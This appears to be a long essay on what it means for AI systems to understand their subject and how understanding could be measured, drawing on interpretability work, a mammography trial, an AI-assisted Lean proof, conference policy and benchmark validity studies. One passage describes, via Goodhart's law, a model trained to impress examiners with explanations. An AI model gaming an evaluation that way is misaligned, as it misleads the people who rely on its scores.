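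There is now some direct evidence that orderly representations help learning. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, paired a network with a second one that learns to compress its activations, and rewarded the first network when its activations were easy to compress. With this reward, a transformer learning division modulo 97 reached 99% accuracy on new problems in about a twelfth as many training steps. Two of Kumar's co-authors also worked on this study, and its arithmetic task is known to have a regular solution.

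The evidence that large language models have the same disorder is much weaker. Kumar and colleagues report that GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers but got the same sum wrong with chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 did not make the mistake, and they acknowledge that this could mean either a better representation or just better coverage. Also, representing symmetry would help little in a network that draws one skull, but it might help in one trained on millions of faces. They leave testing this to future work.

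### What these methods can miss

Researchers could explain the addition network because it had one layer and performed a single task. In large models, they explain particular features or prompts and leave most of the rest unexplained. Beckmann and Queloz note that the main tool for separating out features, a second network called a sparse autoencoder, is still disputed because some of the features it finds may be artefacts of the method. A clear account of how Claude adds 36 and 59 is therefore good evidence of how it does that sum, but weaker evidence of how it does arithmetic in general.

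Researchers also find mostly what they think to look for. For some months, Othello-GPT seemed to have no simple representation of the board, but it had one organised by current player and opponent instead of by colour. A failed probe may mean only that the researcher chose the wrong labels. These methods would be especially likely to miss understanding that took an unfamiliar form, which is a serious problem for anyone using them to show that understanding is absent.

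The opposite mistake is to assume that a good representation, once found, governs what the model does. Beckmann and Queloz describe research on arguments of the form "All A are B, all B are C, so some A are C". The models contained a mechanism that handled the logic correctly whatever the words meant, but other mechanisms responded to whether the statements were plausible, and these could outweigh it. So a model was less likely to accept a valid argument about apples being institutions than one about apples being fruits. Like the person who constantly misapplies Newton's law, a model that often fails to follow the rule when the statements are implausible has a poor grasp of what makes an argument valid.

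## The argument for requiring understanding, and the replies

Working out how even a small network reaches its answers takes researchers a lot of effort, so anyone who wants to make understanding part of the criterion of success has to say what it adds to a good score. Queloz and Beckmann suggest an answer by asking why people have a concept of understanding. People constantly have to decide whom to rely on and learn from. An airline passenger, for example, can't watch the pilot deal with every possible fault before boarding, but wants the pilot to have robust competence, the ability to succeed reliably across varied and unfamiliar situations. People look for understanding because it is a good sign of that ability.

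One can turn this into an argument about AI:

1. We need systems that succeed in unfamiliar cases.
2. A record of past success includes few such cases.
3. A system that understands its subject is likely to succeed in them.
4. Testing for understanding is cheaper and more reliable than collecting a longer record.
5. So the criterion of success should include understanding.

Queloz and Beckmann defend the ideas behind the first four lines mainly as they apply to people. They don't go as far as the conclusion, although they also say that nobody can infer understanding from predictive success alone.

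Their example of a car engine makes the argument plausible. A novice driver knows to pull over if the temperature gauge is in the red. A mechanic knows that the radiator cools a fluid, that this fluid keeps the engine from overheating, and that a faulty thermostat can stop the fluid from circulating. An employer could watch them both drive for a year and see no difference if the engine never overheated, but would find the difference in minutes by asking them a few questions about the cooling system.

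### Competence as the goal

The philosopher Robert Brandom thinks that understanding is simply practical mastery. On his view, a student who wants to understand mathematics should practise the moves until she can make them herself, rather than wait for some "inner light" to go on. Philipp Koralus says that competence is what matters in understanding, in AI as well as in people. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) similarly advises asking what tasks a system can reliably perform instead of whether it has a mind.

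Queloz and Beckmann reply that competence is about what someone succeeds in doing, while understanding is about how their mind is organised. For example, two students can get the same marks even if only one could solve next year's problems.

That is true, but Koralus doesn't have to deny it. The student who would fail next year is also less competent, so Koralus can prefer the other student without mentioning understanding. On Queloz and Beckmann's own account, people look for understanding because it indicates competence. Similarly, a bank asks about a borrower's income to predict whether she will repay a loan. Once she has repaid it, the bank no longer cares what she earns. The argument therefore supports including understanding in the criterion only as evidence of success that nobody has observed yet. How useful that evidence is depends on what other evidence people can get.

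### Familiar cases and checked answers

Some machines, unlike pilots, don't have to handle unfamiliar situations. If the post office uses its digit reader only at the branch that supplied the test images, the manager can learn nearly everything she needs to know from a test score of 95%.

An unreliable system can also be useful if something checks each of its answers. Suppose a program finds a correct proof in one attempt out of a hundred, and a computer can check whether each proof is correct. After 500 independent attempts, the chance of at least one correct proof is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99.3%. The program is not robustly competent, but its users can reject every wrong proof.

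The argument for requiring understanding is strongest for systems that will be used in new conditions and whose answers nobody can check in time. A lung classifier in a new hospital is one example, since doctors may not learn that it missed a disease until the patient gets worse.

### A million tests

Queloz and Beckmann say that we usually see only a small part of a person's past performance. We can test machines far more extensively. An examiner might spend an hour with a trainee pilot, whereas engineers can use many copies of a model to test it on a million cases. The results also apply to every identical copy, while one pilot's record is no guide to another's.

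If a system passes n independent tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than about 3/n of such cases. The limit is 1% after 300 tests and three in a million after a million tests, and no human professional has a record like that.

But the rule covers only cases like those in the test. Even a very large record can be weak evidence about other cases because its own cases are too alike, as with the handshake table and the pneumonia network.

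Testing a machine also requires knowing the right answers, which can be harder than running the test. A computer can easily produce a million sums with their totals. But to find out which mammograms show a cancer that radiologists missed, researchers may have to wait two years to see which women fall ill.

### Success without understanding

The argument also assumes that understanding makes success in new cases likely. Queloz and Beckmann acknowledge that other things can also make it likely. Achilles was formidable in battle mostly because of his strength, speed and reflexes rather than a good theory of combat. A machine might likewise cope with most situations because its training covered so many of them.

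Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, argue that much reasoning needs no understanding. They discuss reasoning models, which developers train partly by rewarding answers that a program can check, for example in mathematics or coding. These models can try a line of reasoning, notice a mistake and start again. Kempt and Lavie think this imitation of a person thinking aloud is itself a kind of reasoning, because it solves problems and produces new information. They point out that people also use rules of thumb without fully grasping the principles behind them.

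They are probably right that a system can reason usefully without meeting every philosophical requirement for understanding. But they also say that this reasoning is brittle and goes wrong where common sense would help, and that some problems are very hard or impossible to solve without understanding. If so, the systems they describe lack both understanding and robust competence, as Queloz and Beckmann would expect.

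Kempt and Lavie mostly assume that the models don't understand. Someone with a model-based account of understanding could answer that the models' successes come from partial understanding, since researchers have found a working representation of the board inside Othello-GPT and a general method of addition inside another small network. Leading models have also become much more reliable since the first reasoning models appeared. This might be because they understand more or because reliability doesn't require understanding, and we can't tell which from their scores alone.

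### Signs that work for people

Queloz and Beckmann list the main signs of understanding. A person who understands a subject can explain its principles concisely, predict new data, solve hard problems and say what would happen if things were different. Her mistakes also follow a pattern, as when a physics student's errors all come from ignoring air resistance. Queloz and Beckmann say these signs work because it is difficult, "at least for human agents", to show them all consistently without a good mental model.

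Explaining a concept without understanding it may be easier for a language model, which has trained on countless explanations written by people who did understand. In the potemkin study, models that defined a concept correctly often failed to apply it. Success on hard problems can also mislead. An examiner who sees a student solve a difficult equation can nearly always safely assume that the student can solve easy ones. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses the term "jagged intelligence" for AI that is superhuman at some things and fails at very basic ones. An examiner has to test such a system on easy questions as well as hard ones.

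Judging machines by human signs of understanding can also make them look less capable than they are. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes an "anthropocentric bias", the habit of dismissing an ability because a machine doesn't show it in a human way. For example, psychologists test whether children know that other people can have false beliefs. A language model might fail such a test because it can't answer in the required format, even though it gives the right ending a higher probability than the wrong one. The primatologist Frans de Waal complained of a similar attitude to animals. Chen and colleagues report that the philosopher Cameron Buckner proposed that AI researchers learn from comparative psychologists, who try to design tests that are fair to each species.

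Signs of understanding can also become less reliable when developers aim for them. Chen and colleagues mention Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If a company trains a model to impress examiners with its explanations, those explanations become weaker evidence that the model understands.

The claim that understanding is easier to test than competence is often false for machines. Inspecting a large model's internals takes far more work than running it on another thousand questions, and it reveals only part of the model's method.

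The part of the argument that survives is about how to choose test questions. Hard cases and "what if" questions are performance tests, with answers that an examiner can mark right or wrong. One question chosen because it separates the right rule from a likely wrong one can be worth more than thousands of ordinary questions. Koralus could accept this, since choosing questions like this also tests competence well.

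### Proven accuracy in medicine

The philosopher Alex John London argues that in medicine, proven accuracy matters more than explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still aren't sure why lithium stabilises mood. Aristotle noticed that healers with experience but no theory could get better results than people who knew only the theory.

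London also points out that doctors have harmed patients by relying on explanations that seemed good. Surgeons used to prefer radical mastectomy, which removes as much of the breast tissue as possible, because they believed it made the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials showed that the theory was false. In another trial, researchers gave large doses of beta-carotene and retinol to people at high risk of lung cancer. They stopped the trial early because those people were developing lung cancer and dying at higher rates than the control group.

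These cases are a problem for anyone who wants to test for understanding by asking questions. The surgeons could have stated a principle, explained why it favoured their operation and said what would happen if a colleague removed less tissue, so they would have sounded as if they understood breast cancer. Queloz and Beckmann can reply that the surgeons had a bad model and so understood less than they thought. But it took trials to discover that, and testing for understanding was meant to reveal it sooner.

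One case that seems to favour explanation is a neural network that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. It ranked patients with asthma as safer than average. In the data they were, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them. A hospital that used the network to decide who could go home would have put patients with asthma in danger. The researchers preferred a less accurate model that let them see and change the weight given to asthma.

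London answers that the network correctly predicted who dies under standard care, and that the mistake would have been to use it for a different, untested decision. This is a fair reply, but somebody had to know how hospitals treat asthma to see that the decisions were different. The network could do without that knowledge only because the people working with it had it.

*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even an explanation that only approximates a system's reasoning can make doctors who use the system more accurate. London could welcome such explanations, because a trial can show whether they help.

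### The Swedish mammography trial

A large trial of breast screening provides the sort of evidence London asks for. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report on a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to one of two groups. In one group, two radiologists read each scan. In the other, an AI system decided whether a scan needed one radiologist or two, and helped them spot suspicious areas.

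| Outcome | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The trial measured whether radiologists who used the system found more breast cancers without raising more false alarms, and they did. It did not test whether the system understood breast tissue. For a health service deciding whether to adopt the system in similar clinics, the trial's result is much better evidence than an explanation of how the system works.

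The first row of the table may make the benefit look larger than it is. The figures imply that screening found roughly 80 more cancers with AI than without it (about 340 compared with 260). But only about 11 fewer women in the AI group had a cancer diagnosed between screenings (about 82 compared with 93), and that difference could easily be due to chance. Some of the extra cancers would presumably have come to light later, and others might never have caused harm. Knowing how the AI works would not help to settle how large the benefit is, but longer follow-up could.

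The trial offers less assurance if conditions change. Another country might have different scanners, younger patients or less experienced radiologists. Radiologists who have trusted the system for years might look less carefully at scans it marks as safe. The women entered the trial in 2021 and 2022, but the results appeared in January 2026. A company can release several versions of its software in that time, so the version on sale may not be the one tested.

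An old trial of aspirin is still a good guide because chemists can make the same drug year after year and patients' bodies change slowly. An AI system and the equipment around it can change between the trial and its publication. London recommends testing systems on data from varied settings, allowing only the uses that the tests covered, and continuing to check accuracy afterwards. These precautions are sensible, but a hospital can't run a five-year trial after every update. If engineers knew which features of a scan the system relied on, they could at least judge which updates and new scanners required a new trial. So understanding has a role here, but it is mainly the engineers' understanding of the system, not the system's understanding of cancer.

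### Proofs that nobody has read

Mathematicians can sometimes check an answer so thoroughly that they don't need to predict whether it is right. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis concerns the distribution of prime numbers and was the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof consists of 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

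By the next day, dozens of people had compiled the code, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Several independent checking programs accepted the proof, and two further programs confirmed that it proved the intended statement. The communities declared full confidence in it. The proof is correct whether or not Alpöge, Claude or anyone else understands it.

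One part of the verification did require understanding. A computer can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means what mathematicians intended. Suppose someone wants to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but forgets to specify in the formal statement that the two numbers must be prime. Lean would accept a one-line proof that each even number is 1 plus the number before it, as in 10 = 9 + 1. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, about an AI proof from September on the equations of fluid flow, says that people still have to check that the formal statement matches the intended meaning. For the Riemann hypothesis, experts had already done this. They had to understand one short statement, which is much easier than understanding millions of lines of proof.

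The proof might show that AI can solve a new and very hard problem without understanding. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador compares Claude's approach with that of Deep Blue, the computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching through far more moves than a person could. He says the proof apparently needed no new kind of mathematics. The comparison is tentative, because he isn't a mathematician and relied on an automatic analysis of the code. It also leaves out Alpöge, who spent months guiding Claude, according to Torres (2026) in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. The success belongs to a mathematician, a model and a checking program together, and it is hard to say how much understanding each contributed.

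Many mathematicians still want to understand the proof. Torres points out that the checks don't explain it, and cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's view that extracting its ideas will take years. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Alpöge didn't publish a readable paper. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge first said the written version was more than 250,000 pages long, then said this was a joke and the real figure was 60,000.

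Queloz and Beckmann's theory helps explain why such a proof is so hard to read. They say human understanding tends to be simple because people have to remember it, show it to others to earn their trust, and teach it. A system under pressure only to be accurate will tend towards what they call opaque understanding, which predicts well but is too complicated to communicate. A prover that needs to satisfy only a checking program is in a similar position. Haste also played a part, since Alpöge thinks most of the proof's length is probably unnecessary.

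De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, conclude that such code isn't really a proof, because a proof must be something that people can share, follow and learn from. Many mathematicians do value these qualities in proofs, but "empty" goes too far. Number theorists have published many results that assume the Riemann hypothesis, and they can now drop that assumption without reading the code.

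People can also come to understand a machine's proof later. In October, AI proved a weaker version of the hypothesis, and Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have worked out how the proof goes. The mathematician Terence Tao, whom McBurnett quotes, wants mathematicians to give less credit for proving something first and more for digesting proofs, so that a result is "given its right proof rather than its first proof".

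### Explaining a paper on video

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has begun to require authors, though not their software, to understand their work. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says that AI has made it much easier for people to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problems or why anyone studies them. The organisers worry that such authors couldn't answer basic questions about their work or suggest what to try next.

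For STOC's 2027 meeting, nobody may submit more than five papers. Authors must give their names and make their submissions public. They may use AI to write the paper, but must also send a 20- to 30-minute video in which one of them explains the results and the ideas behind the proofs. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* says that the talk should reflect the authors' own understanding, and that an author, not an AI, must present it. Reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk, whatever the paper's technical merits.

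These rules make sense only if a conference has a purpose beyond collecting true theorems. Researchers also go to STOC to learn from one another, and a speaker who can't answer questions is of little use to them. Queloz and Beckmann's second reason for caring about understanding is that it shows us whom to learn from, and that reason is just as strong when a computer has checked the proof.

The organisers also want to save reviewers' time. STOC received about 800 submissions in each of the previous two years and expected between 1,200 and 1,600 for 2027. The public list on the STOC website has 1,665. A reviewer can watch a talk much faster than she can check a long proof, so the video gives her a quick sign of quality.

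A recorded talk is an imperfect sign of understanding. An author may use AI to organise the talk and prepare the slides, and could rehearse an explanation without being able to go beyond it. Turing's oral examiner would discover this by asking what happens if one assumption changes, but viewers of a recording can't question the author. The organisers call the rules experiments and plan to see which ones work.

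### Paid projects

For most work there is no proof checker, and five-year trials are too slow. An alternative is to give AI whole jobs and see whether the results are good enough. In *Remote Labor Index* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues introduced a test that gave AI agents freelance projects clients had paid for, and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

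Koralus would probably like this test, because it measures whether a system does work that people want done, rather than a sign that it could. Whole projects also include difficulties that nobody wrote into an exam, such as vague instructions and early mistakes that affect later steps. The test's results can also differ from those of tests that are closer to measuring understanding. GPT-6 Astra played the games of ARC-AGI-3 almost perfectly in one set-up but produced professional work on only about a fifth of the projects, much less than a client who relied on the games would have expected.

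The comparison doesn't show that tests of understanding are useless. The model might have understood most of the projects and still failed because of details such as formatting, or it might be better at finding the rules of a game than at working out what a client wants. We can't tell which from a success rate, so it is of limited help to a client trying to predict whether the next project will succeed.

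A test of finished work can also miss faults that appear only later. Suppose a shop orders a spreadsheet to plan its stock, and the AI's version looks as good as a professional's, but one formula works only while the shop has a single branch. A judge who tests it with today's figures will pass it, and the owner will discover the fault when she opens a second branch. The judge could find the fault sooner by asking what would happen with two branches, which is the kind of question people ask to test understanding.

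So tests of whole jobs are a serious alternative to tests of understanding when the work is short, varied and easy to judge on delivery. They are weaker when someone will rely on the result for years. The rapid rise from 2.5% to 41.3% also shows that a verdict from either kind of test on what AI can do may be badly out of date within a year.

### Tools, objects of study and therapists

Chen and colleagues think that the kind of understanding we should want depends on what an AI system is for. When people use it as a tool, its performance may matter most, and understanding is useful only as a means to that. This fits mammography, freelance projects and proofs that someone needs only to rely on the theorem. Even then, the case for looking beyond past performance grows stronger when conditions change often and mistakes take a long time to appear.

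A scientist who studies a system to learn from it needs more than accurate output. If a linguist wants to know how children acquire grammar, she may learn very little from a model that produces perfect sentences by a method no child could use. She mainly wants to know how the model works, so an accurate model that nobody can interpret is at best unfinished. Chomsky made this complaint, and it is a good one within science.

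Explaining is part of teaching, so a test of a teaching system has to include its explanations. These don't need to describe how the system itself works. Claude's account of how it added 36 and 59 was false, but a child could have learned to add from it. But the system does need to work out why a particular child keeps getting 85 instead of 95, which requires some grasp of the child's thinking as well as of arithmetic.

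Therapy is the hardest case. Chen and colleagues imagine four scientists who disagree about whether an AI system understands anxiety. One has found representations of anxiety inside it, another points to its excellent test results, a third considers how it was trained and how it interacts with the world, and the fourth asks whether it has ever felt anxious. The scientists could agree on every fact and still disagree about whether to let the system treat patients or prescribe drugs.

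For the drugs, it seems reasonable to side with the scientist who relies on results, provided that they come from trials with patients and not from exam questions, because a patient who takes a pill wants it to work. But some people also go to a therapist because they want another person to understand what they are going through. Chen and colleagues mention evidence that people value an empathetic message less once they learn that an AI wrote it, even though the words are the same. Talking to the system could reduce a patient's anxiety in a trial and still not give her what she wanted, if she wanted someone who knew what anxiety is like.

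## What a criterion of understanding would have to measure

Anyone who wants a system to understand its subject needs a way to find out whether it does. A test meant to measure understanding might instead measure memory, or skill at multiple-choice questions. Psychologists have the same problem with personality. No instrument directly measures how open someone is to new experiences, so psychologists infer it from the answers to many questions. They have to show that the questions have construct validity, which is the degree to which a test measures what its designers say it measures.

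### Tests that share a name

Some of the evidence for a test's validity is statistical. Scores on two tests of the same quality should rise and fall together, which psychologists call convergent validity. They should also agree more closely with each other than with scores on tests of other qualities, which is called discriminant validity. Kearns (2025) uses mathematics as an example in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. A model that does better than most on one set of maths problems should also do so on another. But if maths scores predict geography quiz scores as well as they predict other maths scores, the maths scores may reflect only a general skill at benchmarks.

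The usual way to check this is to treat each score as a mixture of a few hidden abilities. With two abilities, the formula is

xᵢ = wᵢ₁f₁ + wᵢ₂f₂ + eᵢ

Here xᵢ is a system's score on test i, f₁ and f₂ are its hidden abilities, and eᵢ is error. The weights wᵢ₁ and wᵢ₂ measure how much the score depends on each ability. A program estimates the weights from the scores of many systems. A good test of the first ability should have a large wᵢ₁ and a small wᵢ₂.

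A language model's size can distort measurements of its abilities. In a primary school, children with bigger feet read better because they are older. Bigger models likewise tend to do better at nearly everything, so their scores on unrelated tests are correlated. Kearns analysed 4,395 models' scores on 19 varied tasks and found an average correlation between tasks of 0.64, which fell to 0.48 after allowing for the number of parameters. Earlier researchers had found one dominant general ability in such data, and Kearns argues that it was largely a stand-in for size. Kearns proposes a formula in which size affects abilities and abilities affect scores. It explained the scores better than the usual formula, even after a penalty for its extra complexity, and its estimates of ability predicted scores on tasks left out of the analysis better than those from a rival method based on scale.

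Many existing benchmarks seem to fail the check for discriminant validity. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, of which they could use 48. Model rankings from two reasoning benchmarks agreed about as well as rankings from a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark. When the researchers predicted which individual questions a model would get right, estimating its reasoning and knowledge separately, instead of as one ability, improved the AUC by only 0.011. The gain was 0.062 when one benchmark measured whether models refuse harmful requests and the other measured whether they wrongly refuse harmless ones.

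A benchmark can also measure the wrong thing. One question in BBQ, a test of social bias, says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that one can't tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. Rankings by accuracy on BBQ agree more closely with rankings on reasoning tests than with those on other tests of bias. The method of marking matters too. When Desai and colleagues used shared subject and shared format to predict how closely two benchmarks would agree, format had about twice the weight. So if a language model marked every part of a test of understanding, scores on the parts might agree mainly because the same model marked them.

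But low agreement among a test's parts isn't always a fault. Doctors assess newborn babies with the Apgar score, which adds up five signs, such as heart rate and breathing, that need not rise and fall together. Understanding might be similar. On an ability-based account, it may consist of several abilities, and a system could have some without the others. On a model-based account, one good internal model should produce success on many different tests, so the scores should be correlated. The test's designers need to say which account they are using before anyone can judge whether its parts agree well enough.

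Benchmark designers often skip this groundwork. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Most papers (78.2%) defined the quality they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% gave any evidence that the benchmark measured that quality, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. The choice of questions was another weakness. For example, a benchmark that reuses a no-calculator exam will contain numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy, so a good score won't predict how well a model handles larger numbers.

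When two experts independently assessed the same paper for the review, they agreed only moderately, and the review left out benchmarks that companies release without submitting them to a conference. Even with these limits, understanding is a more contested idea than most, and a test of it probably needs the steps that so many of the reviewed papers omitted.

### Five steps to a verdict

Chen and colleagues set out a procedure for making such claims precise. Suppose a company says that its AI understands pneumonia.

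1. Name the system. It could be neural networks in general, this trained classifier, the classifier with access to patients' records, or the classifier and a radiologist working together.
2. Name the target. Recognising pneumonia in adults' X-rays is a much narrower target than knowing how the disease develops.
3. Choose an account of understanding. The claim could be about what the system can do or what it represents inside, and it could include a requirement about history or experience.
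4. Match the evidence to the claim, and narrow the claim if the evidence doesn't reach far enough.
5. Judge whether the system understands the target.

The company's case would probably run into trouble at step 4. If its only evidence is scores from two hospitals, then on an ability-based account it can claim only that the classifier can recognise pneumonia in those hospitals, and it must test more widely to claim more. On a model-based account, the scores are only indirect evidence, however many hospitals they come from, so the company also needs to look inside the classifier.

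A criterion of understanding has to name the system being judged, because the same model can perform very differently in different set-ups, as GPT-6 Astra's scores in the two ARC-AGI-3 set-ups show. Some products also pass each question to one of several models without showing which one, so an outsider may be able to judge only the whole product.

The procedure doesn't specify which account to choose or how much evidence is enough, so two careful people could follow it and reach different conclusions, though they would know which step they disagreed about.

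### Adders, pupils and tables

Several researchers have proposed tests of understanding. In *Evaluating Understanding* (2017), Bieger and Thórisson suggested checking whether a system can predict a thing's behaviour, achieve goals with it, explain it and re-create it. Their example is a small electronic circuit that adds binary digits, with built-in delays so that timing matters.

A system can predict a circuit's outputs from its inputs, or work backwards from outputs to inputs. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1, so from an output of 1 the system should infer that both inputs are 1. Its goal might be to make one wire carry a 1 before a deadline while keeping another at 0, when it controls only two of the three inputs. To explain why an AND gate has just switched on, it should pick the input that has just changed, not the one that was already 1. It might also have to re-create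 an OR gate, which outputs 1 if either input is 1, from one AND gate and three NOT gates, which swap 0 and 1. It can do this by inverting both inputs, feeding them to the AND gate and inverting the result.

Bieger and Thórisson argue that a system might pass some of these tests without understanding but is unlikely to pass them all. That is plausible for a machine that has to learn about the circuit by experimenting with it, but less so for a language model, because many textbooks describe the OR-gate trick. An examiner could make the test harder with an invented component, such as a gate that outputs 1 only when its two inputs have just swapped values. Bieger and Thórisson also didn't set a pass mark or try the tests on any system.

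*On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (2022) gives two conditions, either of which would be enough to credit a machine with scientific understanding. One is that the machine can recognise the characteristic consequences of a theory without exact calculation and use them in a new context. The other is that it can pass its understanding on to a human expert. The problem with the second condition is that a good textbook can also convey understanding to an expert. Requiring the machine to answer the expert's follow-up questions would exclude textbooks, but then the evidence would be those answers more than the teaching.

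The condition about consequences draws on work by Henk de Regt, who later co-wrote *Towards a benchmark for scientific understanding in humans and machines* (2024), cited in *Technological Understanding* (2025), with Barman and two others. A single benchmark would make people and machines easy to compare, but it would work only if the same answers were equally good evidence of understanding in both. The potemkin study, in which models could define concepts they couldn't apply, is a reason to doubt that they are.

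Li, Xu and Li (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Understanding via Structured Tabular Decision Simulations*, did test real systems. They gave nine language models tables of cases, listing for example people's age, education and occupation, and had the models predict an outcome such as income. They then removed one column at a time and measured how much the accuracy fell:

Δⱼ = accuracy with every column − accuracy without column j

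A large Δⱼ suggests that the model relied on column j. Finally, they compared the ranking of the columns by Δⱼ with the model's own ranking of their importance. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

On the income data, the correlation was 0.25 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, −0.02 for GPT-4.1-mini and −0.54 for the small model Mistral-7B. None of these is reliably different from zero, because the table had only 14 columns. On a set of diabetes data, another small model reached 0.95, which is very unlikely to be chance. The researchers conclude that models are often accurate while giving reasons that don't match what drives their predictions.

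Comparing stated reasons with behaviour is a good idea, but this method has three faults. First, the researchers asked the models to rank the columns by their importance for predicting the outcome, not for the model's own answers, so a model could rank them correctly and still count as unfaithful. Second, the income table records education twice, as a category and as a number, so removing one of the two columns might not reduce the accuracy of a model that relies on education. Removing related columns together, which the paper mentions as an option, would help. Third, removing a column that misleads a model raises its accuracy, so the column that causes the most mistakes comes last in the measured order. Counting how many answers change, instead of how much accuracy falls, would correct this.

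### Writing in an invented language

Textbooks can't contain answers to questions about a language nobody has used. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) described invented languages to several models in plain English, without examples, and had the models write in them. To test a strong version of the claim that language models are "stochastic parrots", which only reproduce patterns in how symbols occur together, they designed the languages so that a correct answer would look very unlike ordinary text.

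One task used pairs of letters that are rare in English. A model might repeat such pairs just because they appear in its instructions, so the researchers compared three conditions. When asked for an ordinary story, GPT-4o used almost none of the pairs. When the instructions listed the pairs but still called for ordinary English, the listed pairs made up about 0.2% of the letter pairs in its typical story. When the instructions described them as the building blocks of a new language, the figure was 57%. GPT-4o was therefore responding to how the instructions described the pairs, not just to their presence.

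In a second task, models had to add an irrelevant verb after each verb. All the models produced less similar pairs when the instructions stressed that the two verbs should be unrelated in meaning. In a third task, models had to translate between two invented systems of tense endings. In one, -qw, -jx and -kz marked the past, present and future, while in the other -jx marked the past, -kz the present and -qw the future, so a model that copied the endings would get every tense wrong. Qwen3, an open-weight model, sometimes produced a perfect translation when it could reason first.

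On the hardest task, the correct answer consisted mostly of digits and punctuation and shared no characters with the question. When Qwen3 used reasoning, its typical answer scored 0.65 for similarity to the correct one, where 1 is identical. GPT-4o scored 0.06, and two other models scored 0. These are old models, so their failures are weak evidence about current ones. The failures also may not reflect a lack of understanding, because a model might have grasped the rules but had trouble producing such unfamiliar strings.

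The successes are good evidence against the strong parrot claim. The researchers searched eight large collections of training text for 19 phrases from the tasks and found only one, in unrelated contexts. But the tasks can't show that a model grasps meaning in Searle's sense. In his room, Searle could translate -qw as -jx by matching both to the label "past" in the instructions, without knowing what the past was. Zimmerman and colleagues say they haven't shown humanlike understanding, and they don't recommend the tasks as benchmarks.

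### Six things to measure

Each of these proposals covers part of what people seem to want from understanding. A fuller criterion could combine six components.

| Component | Possible measure | How a system could pass without understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under varied conditions | Accuracy in the worst of several conditions | A shortcut works in all of them |
| Transfer | Accuracy on a new task after 100 examples, minus an untrained system's | The "new" task was in its training data |
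| "What if" answers | Share of question pairs, differing in one fact, with both answers right | It has memorised the usual variations |
| Consistency | Share of questions it gets right in every wording and format | It has memorised the fact instead of the wording |
| Explanations that match behaviour | How much the explanation helps an observer predict its next answers | It accurately describes a shortcut |
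| Internal evidence | Share of outputs that change as predicted when researchers alter a representation | It uses other mechanisms in untested cases |

A consistency score is useful only alongside an accuracy score, since a system that answers "no" to everything is perfectly consistent. Some pairs of "what if" questions should differ only in a fact that doesn't affect the answer, to catch systems that change their answer whenever the question changes. A single transfer task may be unrepresentative, so a test should use many, as the inductive bias probe does. ConceptARC-100's stricter scoring, which requires all ten grids to be right, is useful where a system has to apply one rule to different cases.

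A lung classifier whose stated rule was to look for the scanner's mark would do very well on the fifth measure, because anyone who read the rule could predict its answers. The rule would accurately describe the classifier's behaviour, but it would also show that the classifier didn't understand lungs. So examiners should record whether a stated rule is right about the subject as well as whether it matches the system's behaviour.

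A system is much less likely to pass all six by luck than to pass one. With an independent 30% chance of passing each, it would pass all six less than once in a thousand attempts (0.3⁶ ≈ 0.0007). The chances won't be independent, though, because a model that has memorised a textbook has an advantage on transfer, "what if" questions and consistency at once. At least some of the questions should therefore concern something invented or very recent.

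### Alder and Birch

Suppose two systems, Alder and Birch, advise households on faults in their central heating. Each correctly diagnoses 90% of the faults in a held-out test. An examiner then scores them from 0 to 100 on the six components.

| Component | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under varied conditions | 92 | 74 |
| Transfer | 84 | 70 |
| "What if" answers | 38 | 76 |
| Consistency | 96 | 78 |
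| Explanations that match behaviour | 88 | 72 |
| Internal evidence | 82 | 68 |
| Average | 80 | 73 |

Alder has the higher average score, but if the criterion requires at least 60 on every component, Alder fails and Birch passes. Alder can find the fault in almost any boiler, but it usually can't predict what would happen if someone closed a particular valve.

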